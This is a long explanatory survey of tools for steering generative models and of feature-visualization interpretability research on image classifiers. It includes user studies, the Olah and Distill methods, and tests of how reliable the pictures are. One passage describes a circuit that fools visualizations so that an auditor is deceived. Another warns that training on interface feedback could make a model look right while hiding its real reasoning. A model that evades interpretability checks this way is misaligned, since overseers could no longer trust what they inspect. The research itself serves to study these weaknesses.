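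The same access lets a user repair the model. In about ten minutes, a person looking through example pictures could find 20 units that caused visible flaws. Switching them off lowered a standard measure of how far the generated pictures were from real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time. The distance scores come from pictures in which the faulty units were especially active, so the average picture would have improved less.

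The brushes cover only things that people can name. Online workers described the 512 units in one layer of a living-room model, and only 201 units had a word that appeared in at least half of their descriptions.

### A controlled study with beginners

Most of the accounts so far come from people who built the tools. Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020), in *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, tested controls on people who had played an instrument but had little or no composing experience. The controls steered Coconet, a model trained on Bach's chorales that fills gaps in music for four voices.

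In an initial study, 11 beginners used an ordinary interface, in which the user writes some notes and the model fills in the rest. They got too much music at once and could not tell which note sounded wrong. One asked whether the model could harmonise a single part instead of all four. Another wrote a dark, suspenseful motif and got back music they thought suited an upscale restaurant.

The new interface, Cococo, let users choose which voices to fill and over what stretch of time. It offered several alternatives to choose from, and sliders for conventional or surprising, happy or sad, and similar to or different from an example. The surprise slider sets the temperature, as in sketch-rnn. The other sliders multiply the model's probability for each note by a second set of numbers and rescale the results. Suppose Coconet gives E a probability of 0.6, E flat 0.3 and F 0.1, and the user moves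 the slider towards sad, which favours E flat:

| Note | Coconet | Slider | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| E flat | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

E flat is now the most likely note, but E remains possible if the surrounding music strongly favours it. The method works without retraining the model or modifying its activations.

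In the main study, 21 beginners wrote one piece with Cococo and one with the ordinary interface, spending 15 minutes on each. Each piece had to match the mood of a picture from a card game. To make the comparison fair, both interfaces used the same model and let users erase and refill a passage, and the order varied between participants. Participants then rated both systems from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Ordinary interface | Cococo |
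|---|---|---|
| Control over the system | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Ability to understand the system | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Expressing one's own goals | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Feeling that the piece was one's own | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Learning about composition | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Effort | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Uniqueness of the piece | 5.0 | 5.1 |

The differences in effort and uniqueness were not statistically significant. The others in the table were, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

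Many participants built their pieces one voice at a time, which let them hear what each voice contributed and later find the source of a bad sound. One reported learning how a single high voice can change the emotion of a bar. But participants also misread the controls. Several used the surprise slider to get shorter, faster notes, which it did not reliably produce.

The study is good evidence that beginners prefer having such controls. It cannot separate the effect of the sliders from that of choosing voices, because Cococo added them all at the same time. Its learning score records what people thought they had learned. *Expressive Communication* (2021) pointed out that nobody had yet tested whether better steering of such music models helps people write music that listeners find more musical or more expressive.

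The result is encouraging for Carter and Nielsen's programme because dividing a model's work into smaller operations seems to have helped people think about music. It is also a little awkward, because users gained control without seeing the model's internal representation. Choosing a voice only sets where the model writes, and the sliders only reweight its output.

### Who took the tools up

The clearest long-term use of sketch-rnn is in research. *Generating Sketches in a Hierarchical Auto-Regressive Process for Flexible Sketch Drawing Manipulation* (2025) describes sketch-rnn's generator as still widely used to produce sequences of drawing actions, and proposes a process that gives users more flexible control over individual strokes.

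The music models reached some performers and programmers. Roberts and colleagues released an instrument for Ableton Live, a widely used music production program, that blends the sounds of up to 64 instruments on one pad. Its model, NSynth, took about 30 minutes to compute four seconds of sound, so they generated the blends in advance. In *The Incredible Musical Spinners from Latent Space*, Parviainen (2018) used a Magenta model to make a 7 by 7 grid of loops. At the Sónar festival in Barcelona, visitors walked across a room-sized version of Latent Loops to play its melodies.

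These are mostly demonstrations and single works, well short of the wide use by creators that Carter and Nielsen set as their test. Musicians also wanted controls the tools did not have. *AI Song Contest* (Huang, Koops and colleagues, 2020) studied 13 teams, 61 people in all, that each had to write a song with AI. Many teams took a modular approach. One team wanted a darker sound and a more elaborate cadence but, as Magenta reported, had no control for either, so it had to try three different models and interfaces to rewrite and reharmonise the music.

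### Text prompts

A text prompt is a simple answer to that team's problem, since a user can ask for a darker ending. From 2022, when DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became available, prompts became the usual way to direct image generators, and later music generators too. In Stable Diffusion, one network turns the user's words into vectors. Another starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those vectors. The vectors are an internal representation, but the user sees only the words and the picture.

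The font tool also gave users control that prompts lack. They could define a quality with ten examples, without naming it, and then add exactly half as much of it as before. A prompt such as "slightly bolder" has to name the quality and is much vaguer about the amount.

Image programs kept some direct controls for this reason. In Adobe Photoshop, a user can select a region and describe what should fill it, which is roughly like choosing a voice in Cococo. Some generators accept a reference image, which can convey a style that is hard to put into words. Users of these controls specify where to generate and what the result should resemble, whereas GANPaint's brushes are tied to particular units that someone has identified inside the network.

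Researchers are still building music tools around controls other than a prompt. *Novice Users' Evaluation of Two Multi-track Music Machines for AI-Assisted Music Composition* (2026) tested two composition systems, MMM-Cubase v2 and Calliope, with 98 beginners and found both easy to control and use. If such tools fail to spread, difficulty of use is therefore a less likely reason.

### Variety and sameness

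Carter and Nielsen took seriously the worry that a tool that keeps its users close to what its model learned might make their work more alike. They distinguished two modes of creativity. In the first, which they expected generative interfaces to help with, a craftsperson mostly recombines good existing practice. In the second, an artist such as Monet or Picasso breaks existing principles and finds new ones. A perfectly trained GAN reproduces the range of its training data, so it cannot directly produce a picture based on a new principle. Carter and Nielsen wondered whether someone exploring a model of all painting before cubism might discover cubism, but thought this was beyond the models of 2017.

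Sketch-rnn could pull drawings towards the ordinary. When Ha and Eck gave the cat model a cat's face with three eyes, it drew one with two. For complicated subjects such as mermaids, it tended to draw smooth, rounded lines that looked like an average of many people's drawings. But when they gave the cat model four drawings of chairs, it produced chair-like cats, and blending those gave a grid of designs that hardly anyone would have drawn unaided. The model forced its input towards a cat in both cat experiments, and whether the result was a cliché or a surprise depended on what the user drew.

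The music studies also had mixed results. Coconet became repetitive when it had only a small gap to fill, and Louie and colleagues added the similar-or-different slider partly to counter this. In the listening tests for MusicVAE, however, people chose the model's drum patterns at least as often as real ones. Roberts and colleagues thought listeners might have liked the model's patterns because they were less repetitive.

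Neither finding shows whether people who share a tool make similar things. Cococo's 21 users rated their pieces about as unique as those they made with the ordinary interface, but each person rated only their own work, so they could all have felt original even if their pieces were much alike. Testing this would require comparing the pieces with one another and with pieces people wrote without a model.

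Some of the sameness may come from the interface rather than the model. Latent Loops defaults to a pentatonic major scale so that even a random squiggle sounds fairly harmonious. Users who keep the default all compose with the same five notes.

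## Making pictures of what a neuron responds to

Bau and colleagues could find the tree units in a generator because a separate network labelled the trees in the generator's pictures. An image classifier such as InceptionV1 has thousands of channels, and for many of them nobody knows which label to look for. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described a method that needs no labels. The researchers generated an image that excites one chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and looked at it to see what the neuron detects.

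### Climbing the gradient

Feature visualization keeps the trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image. A program starts from random noise and calculates the gradient, which measures how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the neuron's activation. It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps.

For detector A from the nine-pixel example, the gradient is +1 for each right-hand pixel, which it adds, and −1 for each left-hand pixel, which it subtracts. If each step changes a pixel by 0.1, and pixels stop at 0 (black) and 1 (white), a window of grey noise changes like this:

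```
               start       after 1 step   after 5 steps
pixels         0.4  0.5    0.3  0.6       0  1
               0.5  0.6    0.4  0.7       0  1

activation     0.2         0.6            2
```

The result is an edge from dark to light, which is what detector A detects. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so the program has to recalculate it at every step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps per image.

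In general, the program looks for the image x that maximises

```
v·h(x) − λ·R(x)
```

Here h(x) is the vector of activations in one layer, and v picks the target. For a picture of a single channel, v is 1 for that channel and 0 for the others, and the program averages over all positions in the image. Most of the pictures in the article show channels, which the Distill articles often loosely call neurons. If v contains several non-zero numbers, the picture shows a direction, or combination of channels. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight.

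The target can also be one of the classifier's classes, such as "Labrador retriever". It works better to maximise the score the network computes for the class before it converts scores to probabilities. A probability can rise just because the other classes have become less likely, without the image looking any more like a Labrador.

### Keeping the image readable

Without any constraint, the method mostly produces fine noise that excites the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought this noise was closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They did not fully understand why the noise forms, but it seems to come partly from layers that skip positions or shrink the picture, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

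One remedy, familiar from *Inceptionism*, is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours in a two-by-two window, with black as 0 and white as 1. It is 4 for a checkerboard, 2 for a straight edge between black and white, and 0 for plain grey. The penalty discourages the checkerboard most, but it also discourages edges, which many neurons detect. Blurring the image at each step has the same drawback.

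Small random transformations of the image also suppress the noise. At each step the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, changes its size by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect after these changes, but a dog's ear is still recognisable.

The article's main technical contribution was probably a different way to represent the image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and so do the red, green and blue parts of one pixel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, scaled so that each had equal energy. They also recombined the colours so that the new values no longer rose and fell together. A step in this decorrelated space changes broad patterns as easily as fine ones, so less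 noise builds up. The best possible images remain the same, but the program searches for them differently and may end at a different image. The pictures looked much better and developed faster, though they could not tell whether the new space only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

The strongest constraint is to search the latent space of a generative model, as the iGAN does, so that every candidate looks fairly realistic. This gives the most photorealistic pictures, but makes it unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the generative model.

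### Neurons with several meanings

A clear picture can still mislead. For one channel in a middle layer of InceptionV1, the program produced an image with two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images together, rewarding differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the researchers concluded that the channel mostly detects the texture of fur. They checked this against *dataset examples*, photographs that strongly activate the channel. One showed a spoon with a texture and colour much like dog fur.

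The reward for differences is called a diversity term. For each pair of channels, the program multiplies the two activations at every position and adds up the products. In the nine-pixel example, the activations are 0, 2, 0, 1 for detector A and 0, 0, 2, 1 for detector B:

```
A with A:   0·0 + 2·2 + 0·0 + 1·1 = 5
A with B:   0·0 + 2·0 + 0·2 + 1·1 = 1
B with B:   0·0 + 0·0 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5
```

Including "B with A" gives the vector (5, 1, 1, 5). A picture with only the white right-hand column gives (8, 0, 0, 0). The cosine between the two vectors is about 0.69, whereas two identical pictures would give 1. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosines for all pairs of images, so maximising it makes the images less alike. It can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

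For some neurons, the varied images have nothing in common. The images for channel 55 in layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. Such a neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues later reported that this neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its pictures contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they rejected the idea that it detects some subtle property that cats and cars share.

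Polysemantic neurons make it much harder to work out what the connections in a network do. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues suggested that networks spread a feature across many neurons to fit in more features than they have neurons, which they called superposition. If so, directions would be a better unit of study than neurons, but in 2017 the group had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions. Random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to look for better ones.

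### Tests with people

Dataset examples are easier to produce than optimised images, because a program only has to run the network on many photographs and keep those with the highest activations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimisation is still worthwhile because it separates what causes an activation from what only accompanies the cause. If every photograph that strongly activates a neuron shows a dog's face, the neuron may detect the whole face or only the eyes. If it detects only the eyes, an optimised image could show eyes without a face.

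In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much each kind of image helps people predict what excites a channel. Ten participants looked at channels from InceptionV1. For each channel, they saw nine images that strongly excited it and nine that did the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it. With optimised images they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With dataset examples they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster.

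A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking. When people saw only one image that strongly excited the channel, they were right about 65% of the time with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. People who knew such networks well did no better than lay people. Channels picked for their clarity gave only slightly better results than random ones, even though critics had suspected that published visualizations were unusually clear. The difference was not statistically significant.

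Dataset examples may have had an advantage because the images participants had to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that interpretability is mainly meant to explain what networks do with natural images. However, their task does not test the argument about causes, because someone could choose the right photograph by looking for a dog's face even if the channel detects only the eyes.

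Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test that argument. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different place. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more. They were 323 online workers, in separate groups that saw different kinds of reference image, and two of the paper's authors, who took part as experts.

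Workers were right 60% of the time with no reference images and about 67% of the time with optimised images. But they did about as well, between 66% and 67%, with dataset examples, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The experts did only slightly better than the workers. A simple rule, such as picking the copy in which the main object is least covered, was right 63% of the time without any reference images.

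This is fairly strong evidence against the practical advantage that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert expected from optimisation. The evidence is weaker for fine distinctions, because a large square may cover both a dog's eye and much of its face. The authors acknowledged that the squares' fixed size and shape limited the test's precision.

Both experiments used InceptionV1, on which the Distill group had developed its method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of task with nine models. The models had from 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units, mostly channels, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

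Larger models and larger training sets did not make the units easier to understand. Units in the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder to understand than those in InceptionV1. Dataset examples helped more than optimised images in all nine models, with accuracy of around 80%. One model trained to resist adversarial examples had clearer optimised images than its ordinary counterpart, which would be expected if unclear images and vulnerability to adversarial examples are related.

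The researchers made this task as easy as possible by choosing the two photographs from the extremes of each unit's activations. For two of the models, they repeated it with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply with dataset examples and came close to chance with optimised images. People who can recognise what activates a unit most may therefore know little about its ordinary behaviour. The researchers tested people only on single units, so the results don't show whether well-chosen directions would be easier to understand.

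### Pictures that mislead

These experiments all used unaltered networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a network so that its visualizations were wrong while its behaviour stayed almost the same.

Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image that someone is optimising. The two kinds look so different that E was right 99.49% of the time. Three more neurons combine these outputs, with k as a large constant:

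```
B = max(0, D − k·E)
C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C
```

If k = 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1, then E = 1, B = 0, C = 8, and A responds to the feather exactly as F does. During feature visualization, E = 0, so C = 0 and A = D. Optimizing an image to excite A therefore produces a picture of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*. In ResNet-50, they added units that stay at zero for ordinary photographs and become active only when optimised images produce extreme activations. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

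A company could use such a trick to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, although Geirhos and colleagues thought this would rarely be plausible. Their circuit also adds visible parts to the network. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) introduced a method that changes what the visualizations show without altering the network's design. It also proposed a detection method that relies on labelled test data.

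Geirhos and colleagues next tested an unaltered network, InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it caused with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored near 0. In those layers, the optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of pizzas as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third. They concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. However, they generated images only for units in the last layer, where the correct class is known, so the result is weaker evidence about pictures of channels in earlier layers, which pass through fewer steps.

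Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the pictures alone. For example, a neuron might respond to the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Its activation is 0 for black and 1 for white, and rises steeply around a brightness of 0.1. A second neuron has the same activations for black and white, but its activation rises steeply around 0.9. Feature visualization gives the same result for both neurons, with white as the image that activates them most and black as the one that activates them least. For a medium grey of 0.5, however, the first neuron's activation is close to 1 and the second's is close to 0. Someone who knows only the activations for black and white can do no better than guess 0.5, which is wrong by about half the full range for either neuron.

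They proved that the same problem arises for neural networks in general, including those trained in the usual way. Knowing which images activate a neuron most and least, and how strongly, does not guarantee a better prediction of its activation on a new image than guessing the midpoint of its range. It does not even guarantee that a user can tell whether the new activation will be nearer the top or the bottom. Extra knowledge helps only if it is very strong, such as knowing that the activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

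The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the pictures can still be informative about most neurons in real networks. Borowski's participants could not have reached 82% otherwise. However, a user who relies on the pictures alone cannot know which ones are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using feature visualization to explore a network and form ideas about it, but not to confirm those ideas.

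### Checking one neuron in many ways

The Distill group had never treated the pictures as sufficient. The 2017 article had already stated that feature visualization would not give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. In *Zoom In*, published before these tests, Olah and colleagues answered earlier sceptics with seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves:

- Images optimised to excite them show curves.
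- Photographs that excite them strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and photographs that excite them moderately tend to contain imperfect ones.
- Artificial curves excite them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly.
- When someone rotates a photograph, one neuron gradually stops responding and the neuron for the next angle takes over.
- The weights leading into them form a recognisable method for detecting curves.
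- Later neurons use them to detect things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand, following this explanation, reproduce much of the same behaviour.

These checks would expose the doughnut circuit, since the photographs that excite it show feathers. Olah and colleagues thought even the first two together made a strong case. The optimised image gives evidence about what causes the neuron to fire, and the photographs show whether it also responds to something else.

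Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined one of these neurons in detail in *Curve Detectors*. Simple drawings of curves raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Dataset examples alone might have suggested a clock detector, because many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks. The drawings and optimised images helped to distinguish what caused the neuron to activate from what was only correlated with its activation.

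Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to them. The strongest activations came almost entirely from images with curves, but such activations were rare. Images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The authors attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, and further analysis did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but a sceptic could still reasonably question that explanation. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

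The work on curves is the best answer to the critics, but it took a lot of effort to study one feature, and that feature is unusually easy to draw. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that running even their simple two-choice test on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 dollars.

### Newer methods

The original method often produces repetitive patterns on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to MACO, also describes an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and optimises only the wave's phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The program therefore cannot create noise by strengthening the fine waves.

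Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that MACO still produced repetitive patterns on some large networks, and they stopped maximising the activation. Their program takes photographs that excite the chosen neuron and records how often each channel in earlier layers is weakly or strongly active. It then searches for an image with a similar spread of activations. An image covered in dozens of eyes would have too many strong activations and match poorly. In their measurements and a user study, the images were easier to understand than those from earlier methods, though complicated arrangements of objects remained difficult.

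This change brings back some of the confusion between causes and correlations that optimisation was meant to avoid. Photographs that excite a beak detector may also contain grass, so a program that matches them may draw grass. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating how much each earlier activation contributes to the chosen neuron and giving more weight to those that contribute most. How well their pictures separate causes from correlations therefore depends on how good those estimates are.

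*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the task with covered patches, using three networks and 174 participants. A control group saw no visualizations. Both the network and the visualization condition had a significant effect on how often people chose correctly.

Researchers can also check this kind of picture against the brain, because they already know what some parts of it respond to. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used activations from an image classifier to predict people's brain scans. They then optimised images to raise the predicted response at single points in the brain, and the images broadly matched what was already known about those areas.

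*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to another model of brain responses. The image optimised for a face-selective area raised the model's predicted response about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The paper cautions that the stronger response does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

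## Combining techniques into one interface

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined pictures of what excites a channel with other techniques, to show whether the channel is active in a particular photograph and whether it affects the classifier's answer. The pictures do not show either of these on their own. The paper's main example is a photograph of a Labrador puppy beside a kitten, for which "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" are both reasonable labels. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wanted a user to see what InceptionV1 detects in the photograph, where it detects it, and how this changes the scores for the two labels.

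### Replacing numbers with pictures

A layer with 512 channels produces 512 activations at the position of the dog's ear. Olah and Satyanarayan wrote in their blog post that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" means little even to an expert. A *semantic dictionary* pairs each activation with the feature visualization of its channel and sorts the pairs by strength. The user sees a row of pictures instead of numbered channels, with floppy ears, dog snouts and fur near the front.

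Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used pictures to show what neurons detect because they thought words, though simpler, would lose too much. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the length and droopiness of the ears and in what surrounds them, and the label "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Some familiar sights, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, have no short name, and a network may also learn abstractions that no human language has words for. For a network that processes sound, the researchers expected short audio clips to work better than pictures.

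Each picture can mislead because it shows what would excite a channel most, even if the channel is only moderately active in the photograph. The tests by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suggest that such pictures are a poor guide to anything but the strongest activations. A channel that responds to both cats and cars also gets the same picture whichever is in the photograph. The article suggested showing several varied pictures for such a channel, or building the dictionary from channel combinations with clearer meanings.

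To extend the same idea to the whole photograph, a program optimises an image for the entire activation vector at each position and arranges the images in a grid. In the early layer mixed3a, the cells mostly show edges, while in the later layer mixed4d they show more complex shapes and parts of animals.

An optimised image can look as vivid where the network barely responded as where it responded strongly, so the interface scales each cell's area by the length of its activation vector. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so their pictures should look much alike. Their lengths are 5 and 10, so the second gets twice the area.

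### From the ear to the label

To estimate how much an activation contributed to a label, the interfaces use a simple form of attribution:

```
attribution = activation × gradient
```

The gradient here is the rate at which the label's score rises as the activation increases. Suppose the dog's ear and the cat's whiskers overlap at one position. A floppy-ear channel there has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.4 for "Labrador retriever", so it contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. A whisker channel has an activation of 5 and a gradient of −0.1, so it contributes 5 × −0.1 = −0.5. The ear channel matters more to this label even though the whisker channel is more active.

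The table adds a second position, at the cat's mouth:

| Position | Floppy-ear channel | Whisker channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear and whiskers | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cat's mouth | 0 × 0.4 = 0 | 7 × (−0.1) = −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

The totals on the right are the attribution by position. They show where the evidence for a Labrador is, but hide the evidence against it at the first position. The totals at the bottom are the attribution by channel. They show which detectors mattered, but not where.

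Attribution by position usually appears as a *saliency map*, a heat map of the pixels that most affected the classification. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues objected that a single pixel means little by itself, and that the map covers only one class at a time. They calculated attribution from each position in the hidden layers (those between the input and the output) to all 1,000 classes. The interface compresses each position's 1,000 numbers into a colour and lays the colours over the grid of pictures. When the user points at a cell, a legend lists the classes it supports most.

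The interface shows attribution by channel as a list of the most important channels, each with its picture. Pointing at a channel brings up a heat map of where it was active in the photograph.

The calculation can also use a channel in a later layer instead of the label. The user can then select the floppy-ear channel and see which earlier channels raised its activation and which later channels it supports.

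Parts of InceptionV1 pass on only the largest activation in each small window, which makes attribution by position noisy. If a window contains 3 and 1, the 3 gets the whole gradient and the 1 gets none. The researchers instead divided the gradient in proportion to the activations, so the 3 would get three quarters. They also cancelled out a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. These changes make the maps easier to read, but the maps no longer use the network's exact gradient.

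### Six groups for a whole layer

These interfaces can still overwhelm a user. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated that it would take hours to examine all the channels that slightly affect a single classification. They therefore combined neurons that tend to be active together, using non-negative matrix factorization.

Take a layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, which has 100,352 activations. A program writes them as a table A, with one row for each of the 196 positions and one column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

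```
A  ≈  W H

A:  196 × 512  =  100,352 numbers
W:  196 × 6    =    1,176 numbers
H:    6 × 512  =    3,072 numbers
```

With six groups, W and H together contain 4,248 numbers. Each column of W gives one group's strength at every position, and the interface draws this column as a heat map. Each row of H gives the mixture of channels in one group, and the interface draws this row as a feature visualization. The user therefore sees six heat maps and six feature visualizations.

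No entry in W or H may be negative, so the groups cannot cancel one another out. This suits InceptionV1, whose activations in these layers are never negative. The rule makes the approximation less efficient, but the researchers found it gave more independent and meaningful groups.

The nine-pixel picture shows what such a summary loses. Its four positions and two edge detectors give a table of eight activations. With only one group, the best approximation is

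```
A = 0 0     W = 0     H = 1 1     W H = 0 0
    2 0         1                       1 1
    0 2         1                       1 1
    1 1         1                       1 1
```

The last three rows of A represent an edge between left and right, an edge between top and bottom, and a corner. These rows are identical in WH, but a second group would restore the difference between them. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of similar methods for language models, notes that it is hard to decide how many groups to use.

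A summary of activations can also lose a small but important activation. An activation of 0.5 with a gradient of 4 contributes 2 to the score, more than the floppy ear's 1.2, yet leaving it out barely worsens the approximation of A. The article therefore suggested choosing what to factorize according to the user's question: activations to learn what the network detected, gradients to learn what would change its answer, and attributions to learn what caused the answer.

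The program groups channels that are active together in one photograph, so the groups apply only to that photograph. In the picture of the puppy and the kitten, fur and floppy ears might form one group. That group would describe a photograph of an adult cat badly, since the cat has fur but not floppy ears. Two photographs are hard to compare because each needs its own groups.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem for a network that plays the video game CoinRun. They factorized a few thousand frames together, so each group kept its meaning from one frame to the next. Factorizing attributions picked out more important features than factorizing activations. A drawback of sharing the groups was that in some unusual frames much of the attribution fell outside all of them. Sparse features later replaced factorization for much of this work.

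Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also wanted the groups in one layer to build up into the groups in the next. They divided each activation among the later groups in proportion to the absolute value of its attribution to each. For example, an activation of 4 with attributions of 3 and −1 to two later groups would be split into 3 and 1. They then factorized the enlarged table. They were not confident that this was the best method and expected others to improve on it.

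### A grammar of interfaces

The article describes all these displays with a single grammar. A designer chooses which layers to show, how to divide them into *atoms*, what content to show about the atoms, how to present it, and which operations to apply. The interface that compares the two labels for the Labrador photograph has these parts:

| Part | Options | Choice in this interface |
|---|---|---|
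| Layers | One or more layers | mixed4d |
| Atoms | Neurons, positions, channels or groups | Channels |
| Content | Activations or attributions | Both |
| Style of presentation | Feature visualizations or ordinary charts and heat maps | Both |
| Operations | Filtering, or moving from one set of atoms to another | Keep the channels that matter to the two labels, and show a heat map when the user points at one |

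Changing one row gives a different interface. For instance, replacing channels with groups gives the user a short summary instead of a long list. Four kinds of atom, two kinds of content and two styles already allow 16 simple displays of one layer. The grammar helps a designer find these alternatives, but only a trial with users can show which works best.

The grammar could also be extended to include training examples. Researchers had already developed ways to estimate which examples most influenced a classifier's answer. An interface could show which photographs most caused the floppy-ear detector to respond, or caused it to raise the Labrador score. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also imagined comparing several networks, or one network at different stages of training. A designer would first have to work out which neurons in one network correspond to those in the other.

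### Training a model through its interface

If the grammar also includes the network's weights, an interface can be used to change the network. Many goals are hard to write as a formula, and one alternative is to train on people's judgements of a model's answers. But bias may be too subtle for a person to notice in individual answers, and a bad way of reaching decisions may never cause a visible problem during training. The article proposed that people also give feedback on how the model reaches its decisions.

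The dumbbells in *Inceptionism* are a simple example. If a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a dumbbell, a person who sees only the answer will approve it. If the interface also shows a large contribution from an arm detector, the person could mark the reasoning as wrong. With nearly all the techniques in the article, a program can calculate how each weight affects the display, so training could then adjust the weights to reduce the arm detector's contribution.

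Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues warned that training a model this way optimises it to look right in the interface, and that it might mislead its users. For example, training might replace the arm's single contribution of 1.2 with 60 contributions of 0.02. An interface that lists only the largest contributions would then omit the arm, although the arm would still raise the score just as much. They reported no experiment testing the proposal, but researchers later tried training with signals from inside models.

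### How reliable is attribution?

The warning assumes that the interface was accurate before training began. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledged that recent research had found many attribution methods unreliable. They used a simple one because they considered it replaceable, and expected better methods to improve the interfaces later. That is reasonable for designing a display, but a user who wants to know why the network chose "Labrador retriever" needs accurate attributions.

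Neurons can act jointly, which makes it hard to divide a score among them. Suppose a label's score is the product of an ear neuron's activation, 2, and a snout neuron's activation, 3, so the score is 6. The gradient is 3 for the ear neuron and 2 for the snout neuron, so multiplying activation by gradient attributes 6 to each, for a total of 12, twice the actual score.

Adding the activations one at a time doesn't determine how to divide the credit either. If the ear and snout activations both start at zero, the score stays at zero until the second one is added, so whichever comes second gets all the credit. The article calls this *path-dependence* and suggests that interfaces could show users how strongly it affects each attribution.

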